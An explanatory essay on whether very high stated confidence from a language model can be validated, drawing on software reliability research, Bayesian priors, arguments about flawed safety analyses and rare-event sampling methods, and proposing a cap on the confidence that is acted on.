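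**Conditions outside the tested range.** NASA's engineers predicted O-ring erosion from a formula fitted to data, some of which came from a similar material. The measurements varied by up to a factor of two above and below the curve, so erosion could easily have been twice as deep as predicted, even under familiar conditions. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, and unexpectedly, more debris struck the Shuttle during launch. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80%. Foam from the tank destroyed the Shuttle Columbia in 2003.

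A language model's confidence may likewise be accurate only for questions like those used to train, recalibrate or test it. Random splits of one question set can't reveal this, because both parts contain the same kinds of question. The tester should leave out whole subjects, languages or time periods when recalibrating the model, then compare observed and expected errors on the questions left out. If the ratio of observed to expected errors is much higher on those questions than on familiar ones, the accuracy of the model's confidence doesn't carry over to new conditions.

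## Judging confidence that no test can reach

Suppose a model puts the chance that its answer is wrong at one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that claim directly takes about three million independent answers without an error. A program could generate that many arithmetic problems, but nobody could write and check three million unrelated questions about medicine or law. The answer key would also need fewer than about one error per ten million questions, or its mistakes would inflate the error count by more than a tenth. In most subjects, anyone who wants to rely on a one-in-a-million claim has to judge it some other way.

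### The limit that software engineers reached

Engineers met this problem when computers took over control of aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer that must fail on no more than one 10-hour mission in a billion. This requires a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

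Finding and fixing bugs would also take too long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. The logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line, so they extended the line to estimate when the program would be reliable enough. Testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming, generously, that the line continues that far.

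Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing tends to first expose the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a claim about one answer covers only one output. A flight computer may process ten inputs a second, so a claim about one hour covers 36,000 of them. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can verify very low failure rates if a system handles few inputs in normal use and can be run much faster in tests, but they add that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar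 view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back after two decades. Cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main remaining sources of doubt were the equipment that runs the test and the "oracle" that marks the outputs, which for a language model is the answer key.

### How the prior decides the answer

After a test with no failures, a tester can still use Bayesian methods to calculate the probability that the system is as reliable as its makers want. Littlewood and Strigini show that this probability depends mostly on what the tester believed before the test.

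The usual prior for an error rate q is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1)

If a model makes k errors on n questions, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k. The table shows what four testers with different priors would conclude after 10,000 answers without an error.

| Prior (a, b) | Chance that the error rate is below one in a million, before the test | The same chance after 10,000 error-free answers | Error-free answers needed to raise it to 95% |
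|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform) | 0.0001% | 1% | 3.0 million |
| 0.5, 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.06% | 11% | 1.9 million |
| 0.1, 1 | 25% | 66% | 580,000 |
| 1, 1,000,000 | 63% | 64% | 2.0 million |

The first tester is almost sure that the claim is false, while the last two think it is probably true. The last tester learned almost nothing from the test, because 10,000 answers are few compared with the million already assumed in the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example for a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Under one plausible-looking prior, an observer who now gives the program a 50% chance of running for another million hours must have given it a 46% chance before the test began.

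The choice of prior matters even more if the model might be perfect at a task, perhaps because it passes all its arithmetic to a calculator. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% chance that the model is perfect and spreads the other 90% evenly over all error rates from 0 to 100%. After 10,000 error-free answers, the chance that it is perfect rises to 99.9%. It rises this much only because the tester assumed that an imperfect model would almost certainly make mistakes often enough for the test to catch. If the alternative to perfection is an error rate just above one in a million, the same answers raise the chance from 10% to only 10.1%.

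One response is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits what the tester is willing to assert. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares it with a Beta prior for systems that have failed a few times in testing. The conservative method requires roughly ten times as many tests, and under some assumptions, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to cases where the tests may not be independent. In the worst case, the tests depend on each other in a way that makes a run without failures likely even though the failure rate is above the limit.

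### The chance that the argument is flawed

Many very small probabilities come from a calculation instead of a count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the event only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the event and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

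Suppose a safety report calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the report is sound and disaster happens is then just under one in a billion, and the chance that the report is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would lower the total by only 0.1%.

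When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for flaws nearly always raises the estimate. A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but the estimate can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and readers should accept the report's figure, the combined estimate is about one in ten million.

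For the chance of a flaw, they look at how often careful people make mistakes:

- About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted. A statistical model put the figure at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, and suggest 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.
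- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

These rates are only a rough guide to P(not A). Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws may be higher than the retraction rate. But most rounding errors do not change a paper's conclusion.

Their main case is about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more strange matter. Physicists used the harmless collisions of cosmic rays in space to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

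The safety case did have a gap. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. This episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily overlook flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

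Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN by starting from an acceptable level of risk and working backwards. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the formula's second term must be below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They could find no argument for a figure that low and called for more analysis.

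The formula identifies P(X|not A) as the number in dispute, but nobody knows how to estimate it, which weakens this case. A physicist who thinks disaster would still have a one-in-a-million chance even if the report were wrong gets a second term of one in ten billion, which easily meets the limit.

Both unknown terms are easier to estimate for language models. Here, X is a wrong answer, and A means that the model read the question correctly and made no reasoning errors. A tester can count how often a model misreads questions and how often those misreadings lead to wrong answers.

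### Can anyone be 99.99% sure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, doubts that people can justify even 99.99% confidence in most things. In *Infinite Certainty*, he interprets that level of confidence as a claim to be able to make 10,000 independent, equally certain statements and get about one wrong. Perhaps someone could do that with statements as simple as "2 + 2 = 4", but Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone could with statements like "53 is a prime number" if each had to be of a new kind. At 99.9999%, the speaker would have to make a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

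Critics reply that we can be much more than 99.99% confident that 53 is prime. A number below 64 that isn't prime must be divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and anyone can check in a few seconds that 53 isn't. They also reject the test. In an often-told story, someone agrees to pay $100 if 7 turns out not to be prime, then accepts the same bet on one number after another until they accept it for 51, which is 3 × 17. According to the critics, the person had grown careless and hadn't checked 51 as thoroughly as 7. The mistake shows that their confidence about 51 was unjustified, but it isn't evidence against being confident that 7 or 53 is prime.

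Yudkowsky's test is the right one for deciding whether to trust a stated probability, although the critics are right about what one person can justifiably believe about one number. If a model gives both 53 and 51 a 99.99% chance of being prime, its user can't tell which answer the model checked carefully, so the error on 51 counts against every answer given with 99.99% confidence. The test is also more practical for a model than for a person. A tester can ask each question in a separate conversation so that earlier questions don't affect later answers, and a program can check every answer about primes.

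*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, makes a point close to that of Ord and colleagues. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance that a programming mistake ruined the result, or that someone published it with the candidates' names swapped, is more than one in a billion. If the model is unsound and we know nothing else about the race, the incumbent's chance of winning is 50%. So if we are 99% sure that the model is sound, the incumbent's chance of losing is about 0.5%, not one in a billion. In general, an argument that we trust 99% can make a conclusion at most a hundred times less likely than it was before.

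Alexander makes an exception for lotteries. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion. Doubts about how the lottery works don't change this, because even if the draw is rigged, there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The low probability comes from the number of equally likely winners, so it doesn't need a long argument. A language model can likewise be very sure that a particular ticket will lose, but it needs much better evidence to be equally sure of a legal opinion or a diagnosis, where a misunderstanding could easily make a wrong answer likely.

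Yudkowsky has admitted that the 10,000-statement test leads to an inconsistency. He would be more alarmed by a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. One way to reduce the conflict is to accept the critics' point about 51, that a million such statements would probably include some much weaker ones. A high error rate across the group then sets no firm limit on how confident one can be in its best-supported statement.

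### Indirect evidence and what it assumes

If direct testing is impossible, a tester can measure something more common and infer the rare error rate from it. The inference always needs an assumption that the tester can't fully check with those measurements.

Near misses, such as right answers reached through faulty reasoning, are one such measurement. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a risk model also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, its users should compare those predictions with the record. Suppose a language model has one near miss in 10,000 questions, and on harder questions its faulty reasoning leads to a wrong answer one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated error rate of about one in a million. This estimate assumes that faulty reasoning is no more likely to cause a wrong answer on ordinary questions than on hard ones, and that every error starts with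 a fault the tester can see. Counting near misses would not detect errors in which the model simply recalls something false.

Another approach is to break the claim into parts that are each easy to test. Suppose a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and a separate checker misses one wrong answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one undetected wrong answer in a million. About 3,000 error-free trials could support each rate, although the checker's trials must all use wrong answers. But Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at this level. The tester would have to count the cases where both fail, which again takes millions of trials.

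Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built systems tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose two models each get 10% of answers wrong on the hardest 1% of questions and make no mistakes on the rest. Each has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both will be wrong on 1 question in 10,000, which is 100 times the 1 in a million given by multiplying their overall error rates.

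A developer's good record with earlier models offers only modest support for confidence in a new one. If its last ten models all met a reliability target, and we knew nothing else about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives the next model an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones.

Testers can also extrapolate from lower confidence levels. A calibration line with a slope of 0.7, for example, predicts an error rate of about 0.8% at 99.9% confidence and about 1 in 16,000 at 99.9999%. If the model also misreads one question in 5,000 and gets it wrong, whatever its confidence, the error rate at 99.9% would rise from 0.8% to 0.82%, too little to notice in most tests. At 99.9999%, the true rate would be about four times the prediction.

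A safer version collects data at every level instead of extending a line. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive responses. It starts with ordinary samples and sets a threshold that only the most extreme ones pass. It then makes small changes to the prompts that passed, keeps only the new prompts whose responses still pass, and raises the threshold for the next stage. Because the stages' pass rates multiply, six stages with 1,000 samples and a one-in-ten pass rate each can estimate a one-in-a-million probability from 6,000 samples.

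The method depends on the small changes reaching every kind of prompt that leads to the extreme behaviour. The behaviour must also vary by degree, as response length does. A date is either right or wrong, so a tester would need a substitute measure, such as how close the model came to choosing another answer. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so they present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

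### Estimating rare outputs

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing samples from an altered distribution q, which makes the event more common than it is under the normal distribution p. Each time the event occurs in a sample x, the tester corrects for the change by counting it as p(x)/q(x) events, then divides the total by the number of samples. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance under p and a one in ten chance under q. In 1,000 samples it will occur about 100 times, and each occurrence will count as 1/100,000 of an event on average. The total is 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million. If q almost never produces some of the ways the event can happen, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the samples.

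In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They estimated how often a random input, such as a string of Python code fragments, makes a particular token the model's most likely output. To get the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and allowed each method only 65,536 model runs to estimate those rates.

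Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that fit a distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolate into its tail. Both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in the extrapolation methods, because importance sampling has to find examples of the event. They draw an analogy to a cryptographic hash function, a program that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy if we treat the outputs as random.

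*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up, reports that searching for inputs often fails for the rarest tokens and gives an estimate of zero, while the best of the earlier extrapolation methods tends to overestimate. The better method therefore depends on how harmful missing a danger would be compared with raising a false alarm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from single tokens to whole responses. They estimated how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular request by sampling from a version of the model they had altered to behave badly, then reweighting the results. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

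Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings of the same request. Rates for a sample of requests did predict the worst rates among other requests from the same collection. Another model judged which responses were harmful, and they acknowledge that its mistakes affect the estimates, much as errors in an answer key would.

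Wu and Hilton, like Angell and colleagues, estimate how often a model does something rare, not whether its stated confidence is right. To apply their methods to calibration, a tester would have to define the rare event as a wrong answer given with, say, 99.9999% confidence. To recognise that event, the tester would need an answer key that is almost never wrong.

### A cap on the confidence to act on

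A practical rule is to cap a model's confidence, before acting on it, at the highest level that tests and the measured rate of gross errors can support. Gross errors are failures that the model's confidence may not account for, such as misreading the question, receiving only half a document or looking up the wrong customer's record.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 independent answers at 99.9999% confidence in a controlled test, and all are correct. The upper bound on its error rate is 0.03%. In 20,000 cases from actual use, reviewers found four gross errors, which gives an upper bound of about 0.046%. The controlled test excluded errors of this kind, so the user should add the two bounds, which gives about 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300. If the test had covered the whole working system, its bound would already include these errors. With the combined bound, the user should treat a stated confidence of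 99.9999% as about 99.92%.

The cap changes which answers are worth checking. A user who believes the one-in-a-million figure will skip a $1 check unless a missed error would cost more than $1 million. With the cap, the check is worthwhile if a missed error would cost more than about $1,300. The original confidence figure is still useful for deciding which answers to check first, if higher confidence does go with fewer errors.

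The cap may make the user too cautious, because the model could be far more reliable than anyone has been able to show. Larger tests and fewer gross errors will raise the cap. It should also differ between tasks. For example, if a separate program verifies each answer, the cap should depend on how often that program, or the step that feeds it the question, goes wrong.

Regulators have used a similar rule. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini later objected when readers took such figures as a universal limit, because the reliability that evidence can support varies between systems.
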